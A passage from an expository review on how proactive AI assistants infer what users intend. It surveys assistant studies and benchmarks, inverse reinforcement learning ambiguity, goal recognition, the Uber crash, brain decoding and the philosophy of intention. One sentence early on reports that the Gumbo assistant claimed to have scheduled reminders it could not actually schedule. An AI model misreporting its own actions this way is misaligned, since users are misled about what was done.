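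Gumbo ran for five days, silently on the first. Participants rated 25% of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a moving plan that worked back from the move-in date and accounted for their budget and a roommate. About 21% of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It once reported scheduling reminders, although it had no access to the computer's notifications. Many of the weaker suggestions concerned something the person was already finishing or had already done. The participants all knew the researchers or someone who did, and the study did not compare Gumbo with another assistant, so these ratings are a poor guide to how other people would respond.

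### Tests of proactive assistants

Larger tests use simulated users instead of people. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, built a simulated phone on which such a user moves through apps screen by screen, pursuing goals it doesn't state. If the user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate writes that they are out of soap, a good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

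The assistant in this environment has two modes. While observing, it can read information in the apps, wait, or make a proposal, but it can't change anything. Only if the user accepts does it switch to executing, with access to every function in the apps. This keeps a wrong guess from doing damage by itself. Nathani and colleagues ran seven models through 143 scenarios, four times each. Five of them show the range:

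| Model | Goals achieved | Proposals accepted | Turns with a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 78.2% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 67.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 70.2% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 63.7% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

The first two columns count different things. An assistant can have most of its proposals accepted but achieve few goals if it misses chances to help or fails at the work after the user agrees. Qwen struggled mainly with the work itself. Even the best models were inconsistent: Claude achieved the goal in at least one of four attempts in 61% of the scenarios, but in all four in only 18%. None of the models is newer than 2025, so current systems may do better.

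Some proposals were reasonable but premature. For example, the assistant might offer to schedule a meeting based on an email when the simulated user had seen only its first line in a notification. The user would then ignore the offer and read the email. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's.

The better models also looked up more information before proposing anything. *HALO* (2026), which asked people to judge proactive help from ten models, found a similar pattern. People judged 59.0% of responses acceptable when the agent had read relevant files or records, and 40.8% when it had not. The gap narrowed to about nine percentage points after adjusting for differences between situations and models.

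An assistant can also act on a prediction without interrupting the user. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that works in the idle time between a user's messages. After scheduling a project review, for example, it might predict that the user will need slides, then collect the progress notes and known risks. It scores each predicted need for relevance, timeliness, how much is still unknown and how much the work would add. If a need scores high enough, ProAct prepares the material and then decides whether to send it at once, hold it for a later reply or store it. If the prediction is wrong and the material stays in storage, only computation is wasted.

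Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented conversations in which some questions follow predictably from others. For example, someone who learns that their employer matches pension contributions will probably ask how to enrol. ProAct anticipated about 43% of these predictable needs. The number of turns needed to cover everything essential fell by 14.8%, from 8.1 to 6.9, and the number in which the user had to ask a question fell by 11.7%. A version that searched in idle time without first predicting needs saved less than 1% of the turns, so prediction accounts for nearly all of the gain. But the scenario writers decided in advance which questions were predictable, and real conversations are likely to be less orderly.

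Prediction has been slower to reach products. Hu and colleagues describe two always-on personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that can run checks, send reminders and carry out tasks unprompted, but mostly on schedules or instructions the user has set up. People often call such features proactive, though a reminder that a user has set requires no inference about what that user wants. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object that the word now covers simple reminders as well as systems that anticipate a goal.

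### When people want help

People differ in how much initiative they will accept. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on the reactions of 1,000 simulated people to offers of help. They then showed 34 real participants short illustrated scenes, each with two responses, one from this assistant and one from a version without personalisation. Participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time. They turned down sensible suggestions that came too early, too late or during the wrong activity, and they preferred an assistant that asked before it acted. Because the responses were not tailored to these participants, the 62% suggests that the assistant learned some behaviour that people generally like, but it doesn't show that the assistant had learned what each person wanted.

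Experience with the task also matters. In a 20-person study of step-by-step guidance through smart glasses, *Pro²Assist* (2026) found that the help suited people new to a task, while some experienced users thought the timing and content were right but wanted fewer words. Familiarity with the assistant may matter too. Zargham and colleagues report that users tend to prefer that a system take little initiative at first, and accept more as they get used to it. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), 16 people set up their own assistants to anticipate their needs while writing, and their satisfaction rose from session to session over a week. They may have become better at configuring the assistants, or the assistants may have suited them better over time.

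### Words a person has not said aloud

All of this evidence comes from what people do on a device, but electrodes in the brain can also pick up words that a person only imagines saying. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe speech impairments from a stroke or ALS, a motor neurone disease, who had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, including speech.

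Three of the participants imagined saying sentences that the researchers had shown them, while a computer decoded the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence) was 14%, 24% and 33% for the three. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. At these rates, imagined speech is already a possible means of communication. The participants preferred it to attempting to speak because it took less effort.

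The researchers also looked for spontaneous inner speech. Participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to count in words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial. The decoder treated each number independently, so this pattern could not have come from an assumption that numbers appear in order. When participants thought about open questions, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. The method can therefore pick up fragments of private inner speech in favourable conditions, but it can't transcribe a train of thought.

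A speech decoder could pick up imagined speech by accident, because imagining speech produces a weaker version of the brain activity involved in attempting to speak. A decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined speech. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to respond to attempted speech and ignore imagined speech, which was possible because attempting to speak also shifts the overall level of brain activity recognisably. For people who want to use imagined speech, they added a lock that opens when the user imagines a particular keyword. They report high accuracy for both. The safeguards prevent accidental output, but they would not protect the user from someone else who controlled the decoder.

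Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people as they repeated syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly, and linked louder inner speech to more activity in the brain's speech areas. This fits the idea that inner speech is a weaker form of speaking aloud, but the study did not try to improve decoding.

Even perfect decoding would leave the assistant with a problem of interpretation. Someone may rehearse an angry reply in full and have no intention of sending it. (Decoding a decision before the person is aware of it is a separate matter, which belongs with the question of whether there is always an intention to find.)

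### Behaviour, need and welcome

An assistant can correctly predict what someone will do and still offer useless or unwanted help. Shaikh and colleagues describe a habitual procrastinator who uses LongNAP. If LongNAP correctly predicts that this person will watch another hour of videos, an assistant that acts on the prediction will make it easier to procrastinate. They have released a simple prototype, SleepWalk, that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent able to operate a computer, so the concern applies to existing software.

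Predicting what a person needs is different from predicting what they will do next, since people often need things that they would never have done or asked for. A perfect predictor of participants' next actions would not have come up with some of Gumbo's most popular suggestions. For example, Gumbo gave one participant an outline for applying a new theoretical framework to their research. Participants said they had not realised that an AI system could help with such things.

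A person may need something and still not want help with it. One Gumbo participant was planning a honeymoon, and a complete itinerary would have met the need. But the GUM had recorded that this participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered only a few ideas. The participant was pleased that it had not tried to redo the whole plan.

A system can learn to predict actions from the records that accumulate whenever somebody uses a phone. But to learn whether help is welcome, an assistant has to offer it and see how the person reacts, which means annoying some people. Learning from simulated users avoids this, but their reactions depend heavily on which model plays them. In tests by Xuan and colleagues, the same assistant's decisions about when to step in matched the simulated user's wishes 88% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the user, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1.

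People's actual reactions can be hard to interpret too. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 cases in ordinary chatbot conversations where the assistant had proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly agreed in 7.3% of cases, continued as proposed without saying yes in 41.3%, and neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it in 24.3%. An assistant that counts every response except a refusal as consent will greatly overestimate how welcome its help is.

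## What cannot be inferred, however good the system?

Better models and longer records would improve many of the predictions described so far, but some errors would remain even if a system drew perfect inferences from everything it observed. Sometimes the person has not yet done anything that distinguishes one goal from another, and the system only has to wait. Sometimes several combinations of wants and habits produce exactly the same behaviour. Observing the person for longer does not help then, though observing them in a different situation may. Sometimes the true goal is not among those the system considers, and more evidence can lead it to assign a higher probability to a wrong answer.

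### Before the paths divide

Suppose a visitor to a clinic walks down a corridor seven steps long, with the pharmacy door on one side of the far end and the X-ray department door on the other. Based on past visitors, the system that controls the doors gives the pharmacy a prior probability of 0.7 and the X-ray department 0.3. Each step down the corridor is equally likely whichever place the visitor wants, so it multiplies both probabilities by the same number, which the rescaling in Bayes' rule cancels out. After seven steps the posterior is still 0.7 and 0.3. Nobody who sees only the steps can do better than the prior until the visitor turns on the eighth.

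Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call the length of this uninformative stretch the *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment, or wcd. They call a sequence of actions $\pi$ non-distinctive if it could be the start of a shortest route to at least two different goals. Then

$$\mathrm{wcd} = \max_{\pi \text{ non-distinctive}} |\pi|,$$

where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in the sequence. The clinic has a wcd of 7. In their own example, passengers cross an open airport hall to either the domestic or the international gate, and the wcd is 4. Some passengers turn towards their gate at once, but others walk four steps straight ahead first, and both routes are equally short. A single barrier in the right place reduces the wcd to 0 without making anybody's shortest route longer.

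To find the wcd of a larger environment, a program can plan routes for two imaginary walkers with different goals and give them a small discount for every step they take together. The walkers then stay together for as long as possible, and the number of steps they share is the wcd for that pair of goals. The total discount must be worth less than one step, or the walkers would make detours to stay together.

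This definition assumes that the observer sees every action and that people never waste a step. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015) extends it to people who stray from the best route, deliberately or not. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends it further, for example to people who change how much weight they give the future. If people make mistakes, even the eighth step is not conclusive, since a visitor who turns left may have misread the sign.

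The prior can still be very good. If the clinic's records show that this visitor has an X-ray appointment at ten, the system can predict the destination with near certainty before the first step. The limit applies only to what the steps add. But if the prior is wrong, nothing corrects it during the shared steps.

Designers can also change the environment so that people reveal their goals sooner. If an app has separate buttons for "edit this report" and "copy figures from it", the user's first click reveals an intention that opening the file would not. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers this kind of change and the reverse, making goals harder to recognise to protect privacy.

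### One behaviour, many rewards

Once the visitor has turned and collected a prescription, we know where they were going, but we may not know what they value. Researchers often represent what someone wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Recovering this function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the observed behaviour is usually the best possible under many different reward functions. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about the person.

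Equivalent reward functions are easy to construct. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$. Let $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, be a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Now take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

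In the sum of discounted rewards along a path, the $\Phi$ terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting situation, which the person can't change. $R$ and $R'$ therefore lead to the same behaviour. For example, if $\gamma$ is close to 1, $R'$ might include a bonus of about 3 for entering the kitchen and an equal penalty for leaving it. This makes no difference to someone who always returns to their desk, so an observer can't tell from their trips whether they like being in the kitchen.

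*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, they also produce the same records with the same probabilities, so no method can tell them apart from the records alone, however many it has. Economists who infer preferences from people's choices face the same problem, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers who train language models on human comparisons of answers face it too, because many different reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons (*Learning from Failures*, 2025).

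This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the usual model of noisy choice, with its reliability parameter $\beta$, is right, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible courses of action in the same order as the true one. But the guarantee holds only in the environment where the system learned the reward function.

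Suppose a faulty vending machine has one button, which delivers tea or coffee with equal probability. Someone regularly pays for a drink, and the system sees only the button presses. These show that the drinks are worth the price on average, but the person might value tea at 2 and coffee at 0, or the reverse, or both at 1. The difference doesn't matter while the machine is faulty, but once the machine is repaired and delivers only coffee, the system can't predict whether the person will keep buying.

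Watching the same person at a second machine that delivers tea nine times out of ten would separate these possibilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version of this for a similar model of noisy choice. The ambiguity disappears if the system observes someone with the same reward function acting in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. More observations of the same kind would not remove it.

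Inverse reinforcement learning can also be useful without resolving the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The recommendations were for the kinds of journey people already made, so the environment changed little.

### The tea lover and the tea hater

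So far, we have assumed that the person tries to get what they want, with some random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The person's policy, $\pi = p(R)$, is what they do in every situation. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

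Take someone who makes tea every morning. Let $R$ give a reward of 1 for whatever this person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Then at least three explanations fit:

| | Wants | How wants become actions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | $R$ | Always takes the action with the highest reward | Makes tea |
| Anti-rational tea hater | $-R$ | Always takes the action with the lowest reward | Makes tea |
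| No preferences | 0 | Follows the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward | Makes tea |

The tea lover chooses the action with the highest value of $R$, and the tea hater chooses the action with the lowest value of $-R$, which is the same action. An assistant should put the kettle on for the tea lover and hide it from the tea hater, but if the person has no preferences, the assistant has none to satisfy. All three explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so more data, however varied, would not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly. They point out that without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

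The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three in the table add only a few instructions to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. And whatever the true explanation $(p, R)$ is, reversing both parts gives an opposite explanation that is about equally simple and fits equally well, so a preference for simplicity can't even settle whether the person likes tea or hates it.

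The true explanation is probably more complex than the ones in the table. Suppose the person sometimes starts reading the news and lets the tea stew. Most people would say that the person wanted fresh tea and got distracted, whereas under the rational explanation they wanted stewed tea on those days. A useful assistant needs the first explanation, but that explanation has to include when the person gets distracted and how badly. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would need many such details.

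This last step is an argument, not a proof. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. It is hard to see how anyone could design a language that favours the true explanation without already knowing it.

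### What shared psychology adds

Nobody seriously believes in the tea hater. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include standards for rational behaviour. A system can therefore infer what people want, but only if it gets such assumptions from somewhere.

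Language models can plausibly draw on their training text, much of which describes people wanting things, failing to get them and complaining about it. An assistant can also rely on what the user says. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) discusses a diarist who enjoys the company of members of a church but has not decided whether to be baptised. More entries about friendly meals would fit both someone who wants to join and someone who only wants the company. The paper proves that a longer passive record can't distinguish between two possibilities that produce the same record, while a direct statement or an intervention can.

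But saying "I'd like some tea" is also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational tea hater would say it too. The statement is informative only if the listener assumes that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is modest, and it would be hard to understand anyone without it. In practice, shared psychology and language are enough to rule out the tea hater.

These assumptions are less help in deciding whether an action was a choice or a lapse. A habitual procrastinator who watches another hour of videos may need a rest or may be avoiding work, and people who know them well could disagree about which. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.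 A system that learns its assumptions from human text will pick up these disagreements too.

People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume the way people act stays fixed. Someone who is still learning to use a coffee machine will press buttons they later avoid, and those early presses are poor evidence of what they like to drink.

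Any model of human psychology will be wrong in some respects, so it matters how much an error distorts the result. Skalse and Abate found that some errors are harmless. For example, a system that assumes the wrong value of $\beta$ still ranks courses of action correctly. But even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

The formula with $\Phi$ helps to explain why, because the added terms cancel only when the discount factor is exactly right. If they cancel at 0.99 but the actual value is 0.98, a bonus of $0.01 \times \Phi(s')$ remains at each step. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 for one room, that bonus is worth 10 every time the person moves into the room or stays there, which would outweigh a reward of 1 for tea. Two reward functions that looked equivalent would then favour different behaviour. A small error about the outcomes of the person's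 actions can have equally large effects.

These theorems describe the worst case. They prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the result, but not that large errors are common. A sensible prior would make a hidden bonus of 1,000 for being in a particular room very unlikely. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of behaviour did cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The standard models are known to be wrong about discounting. They assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas psychological research suggests that the rate falls with distance in time, so a one-day delay matters more today than it would a year from now.

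### When the true goal is not on the list

A *misspecified model* of a person leaves out their true goal or gets wrong how they act on their goals, for example by using the wrong discount factor. If the true goal is left out, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the goals the model includes, however badly they fit.

Suppose a household assistant considers only tea and coffee, with equal priors. The person boils the kettle and carries it upstairs. The probability of this is 0.02 if they want tea and 0.001 if they want coffee. In fact they are filling a hot-water bottle, which would give a probability of 0.6, but this goal is not on the list. The posterior for tea is

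$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.001} \approx 0.95.$$

The assistant assigns tea a probability of 95%, although under its own model a tea drinker would do this only one time in fifty. If the same thing happens on three evenings and the assistant assumes that the goal is the same each time, the odds of tea against coffee rise to 8,000 to 1. A rule that allows action above a fixed threshold, such as the one Gumbo uses for its suggestions, would let the assistant prepare the tea. If the hot-water bottle had been on the list of possible goals with a prior of 0.02, it would have been the most likely goal after the first evening, at 0.54.

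One remedy is to check how well the listed goals predict the evidence before rescaling. In this example the average is about 0.01, which suggests the list may be incomplete. But any long and detailed sequence of actions has a low probability, so the assistant also has to compare this average with the normal value for a complete list.

Another remedy is to add "something else" to the list. With a prior of 0.1 for this option and a likelihood of 0.05, the posterior for tea falls from 0.95 to 0.62, which gives the assistant a reason to ask. But the 0.05 is a guess, because nobody can calculate how a person with an unknown goal will behave. Even if the assistant infers that the person wants something else, it still won't know to fetch the hot-water bottle.

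A fatal crash in 2018 involved a gap of this kind in a working system. On the evening of 18 March, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes how the software predicted movement. The software classified each object and usually assigned it a typical goal. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

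The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, a case the design did not cover.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
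| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it kept collecting observations without combining them into a path across the road. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to delay braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour, and she died.

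The missing goal was only one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the car's human operator not paying attention because she had been looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. This makes it easier to predict from a person's movement that they will cross, even if the system has not assigned them a goal.

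Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that anticipation in general is "structurally bounded". A system can offer only what it can infer from past evidence and express within a predefined set of candidates. High confidence means only that one candidate fits much better than the others, and the set may still omit what the user wants. Asking the user may not help either, if the question comes from the same set. For example, "Tea or coffee?" helps the person with the hot-water bottle only if they bother to answer "neither".

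Their paper offers an argument but no experiment, and the argument applies most clearly to systems with fixed categories, like Uber's. A language model can describe almost any goal, and one that read about the kettle going upstairs might well suggest a hot-water bottle. It is limited by which goals it considers before it acts and by how much of the situation it can observe. If Dana has promised a client over the phone to remove a certain file, an assistant that sees only her screen has little reason to consider that goal.

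Kaur and colleagues also warn that acting early can hide the evidence of a mistake. Someone who came down for the hot-water bottle and finds a cup of tea waiting may drink it, and the assistant will record its wrong guess as correct.

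## Is there always an intention to find, and does guessing change it?

If the person who found the cup of tea had already decided on a hot-water bottle, the assistant missed an existing intention. But they may only have felt cold and come downstairs to see what would help. In that case, they had not yet chosen between tea and a hot-water bottle, so no evidence could have revealed a choice, and finding the tea determined what they chose.

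Jo and colleagues observe that machine-learning methods mostly treat intent as "latent but stable", hidden but already settled, and try to recover it, while research on human-computer interaction treats intent as something people construct while they use a tool. Inverse planning fits the first view, since even the version that lets a goal change assumes that there is a goal at every moment.

### Deciding and forecasting

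The sentence "I am going to fail this exam" can express a prediction or a plan. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses this example to show that grammar doesn't distinguish the two. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes them by how the speaker would justify the sentence. Someone making a prediction would offer evidence, such as not having opened the textbook. Someone with a plan would give a reason for acting, perhaps that failing is the only way out of a course they hate. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting.

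Anscombe also describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but the man's list is meant to guide what he buys, and the detective's is meant to record it. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in his shopping and the detective made one in his list.

An assistant's prediction of what a person intends starts out as a description that should match what the person does. It can become a plan that shapes what happens if the assistant acts on it, or shows it to someone who has not yet decided what to do.

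In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) distinguished deciding from forecasting more sharply. When people make up their minds, they become certain of what they will do because of their reasons for doing it, not because of evidence about their past conduct. Someone who claims to know from evidence alone what they will do is treating the action as something that will happen to them. On this view, a person can't be certain from evidence that they will do something and still be deciding whether to do it.

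In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that this goes too far. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a certain child, and you trust her judgement enough to be confident too. You still have not decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them, you don't need to put her prediction out of your mind, and your confidence in it will probably grow.

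Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing certain outcomes from *impervious* ones, which nothing the person decides can affect. A genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does is uncertain but impervious, so the patient has nothing to decide about it. The adoption is certain only because you are certain to decide on it, so it is not impervious. This seems right, and it means that a confident prediction need not interfere with a decision. But no prediction can replace the decision. An assistant that trusted the friend and sent in the adoption papers would be right about the outcome, but it would have acted before you had decided anything.

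### Plans with gaps

Another part of Michael Bratman's account of intention makes the choice between hidden and constructed intentions less stark. He holds that intentions are usually parts of plans, and that plans are partial. People settle on an end, leave most of the means open, and fill them in later as needed. The end guides these later choices, because people have to work out how to achieve it.

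By Tuesday, Dana firmly intends to have the project folder ready for the client. She may not have decided whether the budget spreadsheet goes in the folder or on a separate drive, and expects to decide when she gets to it. If so, an assistant that asks what she intends to do with the spreadsheet is asking about an intention she hasn't formed yet, although she already has the broader intention it would serve. So whether there is an intention to find may differ between parts of the same task.

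Psychologists have found that people often don't have stable preferences to fill a gap in their intentions. If they did, the gap would be harmless, because an assistant could infer Dana's preferences and work out what Dana would choose. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. On average the two are worth nearly the same, \$3.95 and \$3.94.

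Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one. Most never made the opposite switch. The random slips that the parameter $\beta$ allows for would produce errors in both directions, so they can't explain this. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price starts from the amount to be won. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

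Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using a method that depends on the question. Participants may instead have had a settled preference all along, which one of the two procedures distorted. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, just as it can't separate the tea lover from the tea hater. But somebody would still have to decide which procedure reveals the true preference, and an assistant that watched only the choices would reach a different conclusion from one that watched only the prices.

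The bets in each pair were also close in value by design. Nobody has shown that people reverse their preference between options as far apart in value as gaining \$4 and breaking a leg. Preference construction matters most when the options are nearly equal or unfamiliar, which is often when people turn to an assistant.

### Choices decoded before awareness

Brain research seems to support the opposite view, that a decision can already exist while the person still feels undecided. In the best-known experiment, Soon, Brass and colleagues (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, 2008) asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. The letter on a screen changed every half second, and participants reported which one was showing when they decided. In 88.6% of cases, they reported deciding within the second before the press.

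A classifier could predict which button participants would press from patterns of activity at the very front of the brain, recorded 7 seconds before the decision. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind nerve cell activity, so the true lead may have been up to 10 seconds. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) puts the accuracy at only 55–60%, where guessing would give 50%. At 60%, the prediction removes about 3% of the uncertainty about which button comes next.

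Predicting choices that accurately doesn't require a brain scanner. In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, a reply to critics, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) report that a person's last button press predicts the next one with about 62–64% accuracy. This raised the suspicion that the early brain signal was left over from the previous press. They tried to decode the previous choice from the same activity and failed, so the signal does seem to concern the coming choice.

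Brain activity that predicts a choice before the person reports deciding could reflect a decision the person doesn't know about yet, or only a leaning. Accuracy of 60% is consistent with a leaning, but it could also be low because the measurement is imprecise. Guggisberg and Mottaz describe recordings from single nerve cells that predicted the choice about 70% of the time, more than a second before people reported deciding. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), a replication with a stronger scanner, gives some support to the idea of a leaning. It found that the predictive patterns became more stable as the reported decision approached, as one would expect if the choice were still taking shape. Bode, He and colleagues, however, describe the process as the unconscious generation of a decision. Guggisberg and Mottaz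 suggest that the early stages may even be conscious, and that people don't report them because the experiment asks only when the decision became final.

The other well-known evidence is the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that starts a second or more before a spontaneous movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that it began several hundred milliseconds before people reported an urge to move, and many readers concluded that the brain had already decided. Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation. In their model, activity $x$ drifts up and down at random until it crosses a threshold, and only then does the person move. In the standard form of such a model, each small step of time $\Delta t$ changes $x$ by

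$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}.$$

Here $I$ is a weak constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, $k$ is a leak that pulls the activity back down, and $\xi$ is random noise of strength $c$. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. Each recording ends with a threshold crossing, so the average shows a smooth rise. The average leaves out rises that fell back, because they led to no movement.

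Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential almost exactly ($r^2 = 0.96$). It also predicted that when a sudden click told people to move at once, they would respond fastest if the activity already happened to be near the threshold. The recordings confirmed this. The fast responses followed a build-up that had started before the click, which nobody could have foreseen.

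They call Libet's conclusion "unfounded" under this model, but add that they have shown only that the build-up could be random, not that it is. *Probing for intentions*, a more recent study, describes the meaning of the build-up as still contested. The model weakens the general case for unconscious decisions, but it doesn't explain the result from Soon and colleagues, who predicted which button people would press, because it concerns only when people move.

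For intent inference, it matters more that participants had no reason to prefer either button. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe et al., 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen people chose between pairs of charities. In some rounds, the charity they chose would receive \$1,000. In others, both would receive \$500 whichever key they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the meaningless presses but not before the meaningful ones, although the evidence that it was completely absent was only moderate.

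Participants had rated the charities beforehand, and their meaningful choices matched these ratings 91% of the time. They matched 99% of the time when the two ratings were far apart and 83% when they were close. A simple questionnaire thus predicted meaningful choices far better than brain scans predict arbitrary ones. The participants had fairly settled preferences before they chose, and these were least settled when the options were close, as Slovic's view would suggest.

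Participants in Libet's experiment had also decided to move before any build-up began. *The performance of mind*, a paper on movement and consciousness, points out that they had consciously agreed to move a finger, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. In Bratman's terms, their plan had a small gap, the exact time to move, and random activity may have been enough to fill it.

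### Finished work for unfinished goals

An assistant can fill much larger gaps, turning a half-formed idea into a finished product. Jo and colleagues name this problem after the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. People contribute to the problem by preferring quick results to slow planning. A single empty text box encourages them to make one request and expect one answer.

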